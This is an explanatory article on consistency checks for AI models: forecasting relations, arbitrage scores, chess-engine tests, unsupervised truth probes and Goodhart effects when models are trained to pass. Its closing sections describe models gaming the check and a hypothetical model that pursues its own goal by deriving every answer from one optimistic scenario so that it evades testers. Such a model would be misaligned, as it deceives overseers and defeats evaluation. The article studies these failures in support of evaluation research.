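# Training a model on consistency checks, and what the checks then show

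## What a consistency check is and what it can show

A consistency check tests an AI model for errors without using an answer key. The tester asks the model several logically related questions, each on its own, and looks for answers that cannot all be correct. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it will not, the tester can tell that at least one of the estimates is wrong without knowing anything about the bill.

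Such a test is most useful where nobody can check individual answers. No human can rate chess positions better than the best engines. A forecast about 2040 can't be checked until then. When a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used chess, forecasting and legal decisions as test cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, because human judgment is a poor standard for a model that judges better than people do. They proposed testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, instead of marking each one.

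Software engineers already had a version of this idea, called metamorphic testing. It gets around the oracle problem, the usual name for cases where checking an individual output is hard or expensive (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.37 can still check that a program returns the same number for the sine of π − 1.37. *Beyond Accuracy* applies metamorphic testing to language models that evaluate chess positions.

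### The definition, and ten relations for forecasts

Fluri and colleagues define a check as a pair of conditions, P and Q. P is a condition on the questions and Q a condition on the answers. The link between them is that whenever some questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. People have to be able to verify P and Q, but they do not have to know the true answers. A model f is then consistent with respect to (P, Q) if, for all questions,

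P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A relation is the logical link that P and Q express, and an instance is one specific set of questions to which a tester applies that relation.

Their example is the 2026 football World Cup. Let x₁ be "Argentina will win the cup" and x₂ "Argentina will survive the group stage". P holds because the first event cannot happen without the second. Q requires that the first probability be no higher than the second. So a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives 40%, the two forecasts cannot both be right, and a tester could have established that in 2023, three years before the tournament. Models still make this type of mistake. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a toy case in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least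 one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, and says such contradictions are the rule for language models that receive each question in a separate query.

Probability theory supplies many such relations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on ten of them in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. In the table, A, B and C are events, and F(A) is the probability the forecaster states for A.

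| Relation | Questions | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, the same event in other words | F(A) = F(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | F(A) ≤ F(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(F(A) + F(B) − 1, 0) ≤ F(A and B) ≤ min(F(A), F(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(F(A), F(B)) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, F(A) + F(B)) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) |
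| But | A; B but not A; A or B | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) |

The World Cup case is an example of the consequence check. Some of the ten checks are much stricter than others. The "and" check lets a forecaster who says 70% for A and 60% for B put the chance of both anywhere from 30% to 60%. The expected evidence check allows only one value for today's probability of A, which is the average of the probabilities the forecaster would give A after learning B and after learning not B, weighted by how likely each is.

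### Scoring a violation

Real forecasts almost never satisfy an equation exactly. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful, so the tester needs a violation score, which measures how far a set of answers is from satisfying the relation.

The main score that Paleka and colleagues use treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a set of prediction markets, one per question, where a trader may move any price. Moving a price from F to p earns the trader log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not. Some set of moves makes money in every possible outcome exactly when the forecasts violate the relation. The arbitrage violation score V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. Prices have to move in response to trades because otherwise the trader could repeat the winning bet forever,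 and every violation would score infinity.

For negation the score has a closed formula. Write p for F(A) and q for F(not A). Then

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the two probabilities add up to 110%. The two roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548. They sum to 0.9949, whose logarithm is about −0.0051, so V ≈ 0.01. The trader gets this profit by moving the price of A to about 0.449 and the price of "not A" to about 0.551. If A happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first market and gains 0.117 on the second, for a net profit of about 0.01. If A does not happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second, which also nets about 0.01.

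Paleka and colleagues used this case to set their threshold, so an instance fails if V is 0.01 or more. The choice is a convention, as they acknowledge. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 score only about 0.0001. The same error also scores higher near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss 100% by ten points, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but score about 0.057, more than five times as much. That seems right, since being ten points out matters more when one of the forecasts is 1%.

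A tester can also look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, across a whole batch of forecasts instead of checking one relation at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, with fixed prices and a cap on the total stake. They asked 15 models, several of them released in 2026, about next-day stock returns, one question per session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least coherent. Incoherence in language models is therefore still easy to find, at least when a model answers each question without seeing the others.

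### Evidence in one direction

If the questions satisfy P and the answers break Q, this violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. It does not show which one, and more than one may be wrong.

No single outcome refutes a forecast of 40%, so when the answers are probabilities, a violation shows they are wrong only in the sense that no one coherent view of the world could have produced them all. The proof also depends on the checked relation actually holding between the questions. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase forecasting questions and removed the bad paraphrases by hand, but they acknowledge that a few of the remaining pairs may describe different events.

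Within those limits, checks find errors that ordinary marking misses. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but stayed consistent across the logical reformulations of a question in only 60.3% of cases.

Passing a consistency check does not by itself show that forecasts are accurate. Suppose two forecasters had estimated Argentina's chances in the 2026 World Cup. Argentina survived the group stage but lost the final 1–0 to Spain on 19 July, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026). We can compare the forecasters by their Brier scores, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. The first forecaster gave Argentina a 90% chance of winning the cup and a 95% chance of surviving the group stage, which passes the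 check but scores 0.41. The second said 50% and 40%, which fails the check because a team must survive the group stage to win the cup, but gets a better score of 0.31.

The violation still guaranteed that the second forecaster had room to improve. Answering 45% to both questions would have scored better than 50% and 40% whatever Argentina had done. But this only compares the second forecaster with a corrected version of itself, and doesn't show how the second forecaster compares with the first.

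Passing many checks at once does not show that forecasts are accurate either. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd, but no trader can build a Dutch book against them on any set of events. Uninformative answers can also pass many checks. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies *negation*, *paraphrase* and *expected evidence*. By the table's definitions, the same forecaster also satisfies *consequence*, *and*, *or*, and *and-or*. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore satisfy seven of the ten relations, failing only *but*, *conditional* and *double conditional*.

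Fluri and colleagues found far fewer failures in their legal experiment than on the forecasting questions. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant a suspect bail, then asked again after making the suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Their explanation is that each case depended on only a handful of features, so the model could follow a simple rule, and simple rules are mostly consistent. The low failure rate doesn't show whether the rule was legally sound.

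### A superhuman case

Chess is where the method meets a model that really is better than people. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It rates a position on a scale from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). Fluri and colleagues let it examine 400 nodes, roughly 400 continuations, per position, which they consider enough for superhuman play, and tested four relations that any amateur can follow:

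- **Board transformations.** On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position should not change its value.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White's setup to Black and the reverse, with everything else fixed, should not change the value for the player to move.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change that player's prospects.
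- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that Leela itself rates best should hardly change them.

The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have agreed differed by more than the stated amount.

| Relation | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
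| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but they are real blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

The spread between the rows matters more for what follows. Recommended moves and position mirroring both used positions from master games, and the first produced nearly fifty times as many discrepancies above 0.05 as the second. A tester who had thought only of mirroring would have come away with a very flattering picture of the engine. (The figure for board transformations is harder to compare. Those positions were random ones that seldom arise in play, and the test took the largest difference over seven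 transformations, which gives the engine more chances to fail.)

The engine is more consistent when it searches more. With a single node, 53.9% of recommended moves shifted the rating by more than 0.05. The figure fell to 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. *Beyond Accuracy* describes later work on Stockfish, another leading engine, which found it much more consistent at greater depth. For each position, there was a depth beyond which the relations turned up no more differences. The engine may well be right about those positions at that point, but showing this would take evidence other than the consistency test.

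### Turning the test into a training target

A violation score needs no correct answers, so a developer can compute as many as the budget allows and train the model to bring them down. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also score groups of answers, and their general recipe has the same shape as the (P, Q) definition: a function φ returns 0 if answers to related questions stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not. The simplest way to use it is as a penalty term. The developer maximises

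L(θ) + λ · E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average of φ over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Stricter versions admit only parameters that satisfy the relation, or pull the model towards the nearest set of answers that does. Pres and colleagues keep L in the formula to prevent trivial solutions. Without it, a model that gave one fixed reply to every question would satisfy paraphrase perfectly.

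The penalty can be a graded score instead of a yes or no. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as this score. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the same quantity as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that some other rewards measure only agreement among repeated samples, which is not the same as coherent probabilities for related statements.

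A third route is to train on repaired answers. The trader's final prices in the betting scheme satisfy the relation by construction, so a developer can train a model that gave 0.5 and 0.6 to give 0.449 and 0.551 instead. Paleka and colleagues suggest both this and minimising the score directly. A cruder method is to fine-tune the model on its own outputs after discarding the inconsistent ones. Violation scores can also change when training doesn't target them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on forecast outcomes improved consistency on most of the ten relations but worsened it on negation.

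Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent of their 15 models also tended to be more accurate, so developers might train a model for coherence in the hope that its accuracy also improves. Paleka and colleagues warn that the model could learn to exploit the measure. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. Fluri and colleagues had already noted a related difficulty, that developers can train and test only against a finite list of relations, not against the general idea of a consistent picture of the world.

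A trained relation is one whose violations the developer penalised during training, and a held-out relation is one the developer kept back for testing. A model can come to pass a check on either kind because it now knows more, because it has learned to commit to less, or because it has learned the pattern of the questions. So when developers have trained a model to pass, a pass alone does not show which of these happened.

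## Locally consistent, globally coherent and correct are three different things

A consistency check looks at a few related answers, but developers usually care about whether all of a model's answers fit together, or whether they are right. A model is locally consistent if the answers that were checked satisfy the relations they were checked against. It is globally coherent if its answers to all questions could have come from a single probability distribution or, for yes-or-no answers, from a single possible world. It is correct if its answers match the truth or, for forecasts, score well once the outcomes are known.

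Global coherence guarantees local consistency, because every valid relation holds in every probability distribution. The reverse is not true, and neither property guarantees correctness. A good score does not guarantee coherence either, as the two Argentina forecasters showed. The invented forecasters below show how badly a forecaster can fail on one property while satisfying another.

### A forecaster that says 50% to everything

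The table works through the constant-50% forecaster's seven passes and three failures, with the arbitrage violation score for each failure.

| Relation | With every forecast at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | pass |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | pass |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | pass |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | pass |
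| But | 0.5 against 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | fail (0.17) |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 against 0.5 | fail (0.07) |
| Double conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 against 0.5 | fail (0.19) |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | pass |

The behaviour that training rewards therefore depends on which relations are in the set. If a developer penalises only violations of the seven relations, this forecaster gets a perfect score. A well-informed forecaster whose answers vary by a couple of points between runs scores worse, so the penalty alone favours the one that knows nothing.

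Adding "but" to a set that includes negation rules out every forecaster that gives the same probability for every question. A constant answer passes negation only if it is 50%, and passes "but" only if it equals twice itself, which is true only of 0%. "But" isn't enough without negation, because a forecaster that always answers 0% passes nine of the ten relations and fails only negation. This matters in practice because training has driven real models to one fixed answer.

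A forecaster can still evade the checks, however, by treating every basic event as an independent fair coin toss and then doing the arithmetic properly. It gives 50% to A, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B", 25% to "B but not A" and 50% to "B given A". As long as the basic events are logically independent, this forecaster passes all ten relations and is even globally coherent. Its Brier score on the basic questions is 0.25, the same as before. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent world model. This may well be true, but this forecaster has a consistent world model that contains no information about the events.

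Repairing the answers doesn't make them informative either. When the constant forecaster fails the "but" check, the trader in the betting scheme moves the probabilities of A and "B but not A" to one third each and the probability of "A or B" to two thirds. These probabilities satisfy the relation, but they treat A, "B but not A" and "neither A nor B" as equally likely. Training on them would produce a more coherent forecaster that still had no information about A or B.

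### Three events at 50% each

The next forecaster satisfies every relation on its basic questions but cannot be coherent. Three companies, A, B and C, are bidding for a single contract, and the forecaster gives each a 50% chance of winning it. For any two companies, it is certain that one of them will win and that they will not both win. The table shows the forecasts for A and B, and those for the other pairs are the same.

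| Relation | The forecaster's answers |
|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence (A implies "A or B") | 0.5 ≤ 1 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0 |
| But | 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Double conditional | 0.5 × 0 × F(C given A and B) = 0 |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 |

Every line holds exactly. Of the ten relations, only double conditional involves three basic events. Its product contains a zero here, so it passes whatever the forecaster predicts about C.

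The three answers can't all be right. At most one company can win, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.5. A trader can exploit this by selling the forecaster three tickets, one for each company, that each pay $1 if that company wins. The forecaster considers 50 cents a fair price for each ticket, so the trader collects $1.50, pays out at most $1, and is certain to make at least 50 cents.

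The trader still wins if the forecaster is wrong to believe the events are exclusive. Since the forecaster puts the chance of "A and B" at zero, it will give away a one-dollar ticket on that event, and likewise for the other two pairs. If two of the events then happen, the trader pays $2 on the single tickets, collects $1 on the pair, and again makes 50 cents. If all three happen, the trader pays $3 on the single tickets, collects $3 on the pairs, and keeps the full $1.50.

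The existing "and" relation exposes the problem when it is applied to the compound event "A or B" together with C. The forecaster gives "A or B" 100% and C 50%, so it must give "(A or B) and C" at least 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 50%. But this event happens only if A and C both win or B and C both win, and the forecaster gives each of those 0%. An answer of 0% fails "and", while an answer of 50% fails "or" on the pair "A and C" and "B and C", which allows at most 0 + 0. A tester who checked all ten relations only on basic questions would have missed this.

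*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a less artificial example, in which a doctor hypothesizes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes. Among patients, each gene turns up in 60% of cases. Any two of these percentages are consistent with the hypothesis, because two groups of 60% can cover all patients with an overlap of 20%. But if every patient has at least two of the genes, the three percentages must add up to at least 200%. They add up to only 180%, so the data refute the hypothesis.

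The mathematician Ernst Specker illustrated the same structure in a 1960 parable, which Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010) retell in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*. A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which of them hold a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted to be both full or both empty, and he always finds exactly one gem. No arrangement of gems could produce this, since at least two of the three boxes must be alike. The trick works only because nobody can open the third box. A tester who asks about events two at a time has the same limited view as the suitor, but could choose to ask about all three together.

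Some evidence suggests that the choice of instances matters as much for real models. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation, paraphrasing one fact in each case. When they chose the fact at random, the classifier was very consistent, and its decision flipped only where its original estimate was close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of the decisions flipped among cases where it had predicted no violation. Both tests checked the same relation, paraphrase. On the chess engine Leela, at 1,600 search nodes, an evolutionary search for inconsistency found rating differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% of random positions.

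### An inverted model

A model that correctly determines whether each statement is true, but reports the opposite, satisfies only three of the ten relations on every instance: negation, paraphrase and "and-or". Negation holds because, if A is true, the model calls A false and "not A" true, so the two answers still differ as they should. Paraphrase holds because two wordings of one statement get the same wrong answer. "And-or" holds because its equation is still true when each term is subtracted from 1.

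A conjunction check can catch the inverted model. "Paris is in France" is true and "Berlin is in Spain" is false, so "Paris is in France and Berlin is in Spain" is false. The inverted model labels the first statement false, the second true and the conjunction true. These labels are inconsistent, because a conjunction cannot be true when one of its parts is false. In effect, inverting the labels makes "and" behave like "or". Here too the choice of instance matters, because the model passes the check whenever both parts are true or both are false. With two true statements, for example, it labels both parts and the conjunction false, which is consistent.

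Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran into both the evasive and the inverted solution in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to read a language model's knowledge from its internal activations without using any correct answers. For each yes-no question they fed the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations for each version into a probability that it was true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The first part of their training loss is a negation check:

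[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A probe that always outputs 0.5 brings the consistency term to zero. The loss therefore includes a second term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0 when either is 0. The second term is not enough alone, because a probe could minimize it by assigning 0 to both versions. Together, the two terms push the probe to assign a probability near 1 to one version and near 0 to the other.

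The consistency checks do not determine which of the two groups of statements is the true one. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their evaluation they used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. With that help, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly with calibrated outputs. In an appendix, they explain how conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is false, and the group the probe puts the conjunction in is the false one. This works in principle, provided the model represents conjunctions properly.

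A global flip is only one way to satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-no labelling of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let h be any labelling, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first part of the loss becomes [h − h]² = 0 and the second becomes min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. The negation check therefore rules out none of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n questions.

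The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many had instead learned to identify the added word, with 100% accuracy. In a less contrived version, the text reported what a person named Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned Alice's opinion.

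On ordinary prompts, the probes did find the sentiment of the review. The consistency term probably contributed little to this, because a simpler method without it does nearly as well. These experiments trained a probe without changing the language model, but the algebra is the same for a model trained on the same loss.

### A coherent false world

The conjunction check catches the inverted model because that model flips compound statements along with basic ones. A second model could flip only the basic statements and work out every compound from the flipped values. It would label "Paris is in France" false, "Berlin is in Spain" true, and their conjunction false. The two models would give the same answers to basic questions, all of them wrong, but the second model's answers would describe a world that could have existed and would pass all ten relations on every instance.

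A more natural example is a model that describes in full detail, including the newspaper reports, a world in which Argentina beat Spain in the 2026 final. Its answers fit together whatever a tester asks.

Adding another relation to check would not help. A check is valid only if the true answers must satisfy it, and a check based on logic and probability alone must be satisfied in every possible world, including the false one the model describes. To catch the model, a tester would have to include a fact that is false in that world, such as the actual result of the final, and that is an entry in an answer key. General knowledge can narrow the possibilities a little. For example, a check might use the fact that the men's 100-metre world record never gets slower to exclude every world where it does. But the world in which Argentina won breaks no such rule, and neither would most of the false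 worlds that a model might plausibly describe. A model that reports what a well-informed human would believe could come close to describing one of them.

With 20 logically independent yes-no events there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, a little over a million, and only one is real. A perfectly coherent model that gives definite answers picks one of these worlds, which may not be the real one. If it gets every basic event wrong, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the constant-50% forecaster scores 0.25 despite failing three relations.

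### When local checks do guarantee global structure

The three bidders show that agreement on pairs need not extend to the whole, but for some arrangements of questions it must. Suppose a forecaster gives complete joint probabilities for several overlapping groups of events, and any two groups agree on the events they share. A single distribution over all the events, matching every group, is guaranteed to exist if and only if the groups form an acyclic hypergraph. Nikolai Vorob'ev found an equivalent condition for probabilities in 1962, and other researchers found the acyclic one for database tables in 1983. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) proves a theorem that covers both.

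Roughly, acyclic means that one can add the groups one at a time so that each new group overlaps the earlier ones only inside a single earlier group. In the bidder example, if we ask only about the pairs A, B and B, C, the pairs form a chain. We can decide A and B first and then decide C from B, which gives a coherent distribution in which A and C always win or lose together. That is odd for a single contract, but the forecaster hasn't yet said anything about A and C as a pair. If we also ask about A and C, the pairs form a loop, and the theorem no longer guarantees coherence. Forecasting questions on a single topic tend to be connected in many such loops, so the theorem will seldom apply to a real batch.

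A different sort of guarantee comes from testing at random. Its best-known example is the linearity test of Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, which O'Donnell (2012) presents in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The test concerns a function f that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Such a function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all strings x and y, where addition is bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function has a simple form: it picks out some fixed set S of positions in the string and reports whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. The tester does the following:

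1. Pick two strings x and y at random.
2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

This is a consistency check in the sense used here because it compares the answers to three questions with each other, without an answer key. The theorem is that if f passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings. So passing a local test on random instances can establish a global property of the function.

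The proof is short. For each set S, let c_S be the share of strings on which f agrees with the linear function for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. There are 2ⁿ of these numbers, and their squares add up to 1. The probability of passing works out as

½ + ½ Σ c_S³.

If this is at least 1 − ε, the sum of the cubes is at least 1 − 2ε. Each c_S³ is at most c_S² times the largest c_S, so the sum is at most the largest c_S. Therefore some c_S is at least 1 − 2ε, and for that S the disagreement is at most ε.

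But as O'Donnell points out, the test does not show which of the 2ⁿ linear functions f is close to. Suppose the correct function computes whether bits 1 and 2 contain an odd number of 1s, and a model computes this for bits 1 and 3 instead. The model passes the test every time, but its answer is right only when bits 2 and 3 are equal. That is half the time, so it does no better than guessing on the original problem.

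A function that is slightly off from linear can also be repaired. The corrected answer at x is f(y) + f(x + y) for a random y, which equals the nearby linear function's value with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If the nearby function is the wrong one, the repair makes the model more reliably wrong. Complexity theorists therefore use the test as a first screen. In *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), it rejects anything far from linear, and further tests then have to establish whether the function is one of those wanted.

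The guarantee also depends on how the tester picks the strings, which in the ordinary version are all equally likely. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests where some strings are likelier than others. The distance from linearity is weighted in the same way, so rare strings contribute little to it. Forecasting has no obvious counterpart to a random string, since nobody can draw evenly from all questions about the future. Linearity is also an unusually strong relation because it ties every string to every other, whereas negation ties each question to just one other, which is why all 2ⁿ labellings satisfy it.

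### Why full coherence is hard to verify

A tester can skip local checks and use an exact method to test a whole batch of forecasts for coherence. With n basic yes-no events, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Each world gets an unknown probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each forecast for a statement then becomes an equation in which the probabilities of the worlds where the statement is true add up to the forecast. The batch is coherent if one set of probabilities, none of them negative, solves all the equations. Bruno de Finetti proved that there is no Dutch book against the forecaster exactly when this condition holds.

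With three bidders there are eight possible worlds. The forecaster is certain that no two companies both win, so the four worlds with two or three winners have probability zero. Each company's 50% forecast then requires probability 0.5 for the world in which only that company wins. These three probabilities add up to 1.5, so no solution exists.

The number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of events. Ten events give 1,024 worlds, and 50 give about a quadrillion. Checking whether forecasts are coherent is known as probabilistic satisfiability, which is NP-complete, as Finger explains. If k forecasts are coherent, some solution gives non-zero probability to at most k + 1 worlds, and anyone who receives the list of those worlds and their probabilities can check it quickly. But finding the list is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability (deciding whether some world makes all of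 a given set of statements true), which is the special case where every forecast is 100%. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP.

Even simple-looking loops can be expensive. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) considers tables that record how often each combination of values occurs, and asks whether several overlapping tables could all be summaries of one larger table. If the overlaps are acyclic, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. If they contain a cycle the problem is NP-complete, and a triangle of three pairs is enough. (This result concerns whole-number counts and columns that may take many values, so it doesn't conflict with the eight-world calculation.)

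NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical batches may be manageable. The algorithm Finger describes never writes out all the worlds. It starts with a few and adds one at a time, using a satisfiability solver to find a world that brings the equations closer to a solution, until it solves them or shows that no solution exists. But someone first has to translate the questions into logical formulas, including any links between them that the wording leaves unstated. If the formulas omit that only one company can win the contract, a forecaster who gives each bidder 50% and gives no forecasts for pairs will be judged coherent. The check also covers only the forecasts in the batch, so a model that passes can still contradict them on the next question.

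## Why passing a check means less once it has been trained on

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) turn this remark into a definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. When people can't measure a goal directly, they rely on a proxy, a measure that has been statistically related to the goal so far. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that relationship.

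Consistency training aims for correct answers and uses a low violation score as a proxy. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight off-the-shelf language models. On questions from forecasting websites, the overall violation score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be the more accurate ones. A low violation score is therefore some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is a weaker reason once the developer has trained the forecaster to lower that score.

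### Four ways to break the relationship

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, occurs with any imperfect proxy. Suppose a developer tests 100 forecasters and keeps the most consistent one. Its score reflects its knowledge, its luck with the instances, and other things unrelated to accuracy. Choosing the top score selects for all of these, so the winner will probably be better than average but not as good as its score suggests. If consistency and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.62, a forecaster two standard deviations more consistent than average should be only about 1.2 standard deviations more accurate. The developer can correct for this by discounting the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat.

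Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when the proxy reaches values so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Paleka and colleagues found their correlation in forecasters that were far from perfectly consistent. Even o1-mini, a leading reasoning model in 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about a model that has been trained to a violation score of almost zero. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything also scores that low on seven of the ten relations.

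How bad this gets depends on how large the gap between proxy and goal can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. If very large gaps are not too rare, the highest scores can come mostly from candidates with an enormous gap, and optimising for those scores can make the outcome worse. For consistency, the gap can reach its maximum, since a model whose answers describe a coherent but false world has a violation score of zero and can have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. How often training produces such a model is an empirical question.

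In causal Goodhart, the developer changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of their correlation to general ability, which makes a model both more consistent and more accurate. Making a model consistent in some other way won't give it that ability. Suppose a small program asks a model for F(A) and F(not A) and replaces them with the trader's repaired prices before anyone sees them. Violations of negation almost disappear, but the forecasts improve only by about the guaranteed profit, which is 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives a similar example with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the learned score may favour length, and optimising it then yields longer answers that are no better.

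Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a model that forecasts whether a project will finish on time might have a goal that an optimistic forecast would serve. It can expect a tester to ask about the negation, paraphrases and conjunctions, so it settles on one optimistic scenario and derives every answer from it. Separate sessions don't prevent this if each copy of the model can independently work out the same scenario. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that later models might not be. A developer shouldn't rely on that judgement for current models.

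Only the adversarial variant requires a model that aims to pass. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, and the developer's own intervention can produce causal ones. Training on a violation score can produce all three at once, because it changes the model directly, pushes the score to an extreme and relies on an imperfect proxy. Passing with empty answers is therefore not evidence that a trained model was trying to deceive anyone.

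### Better at first, then worse

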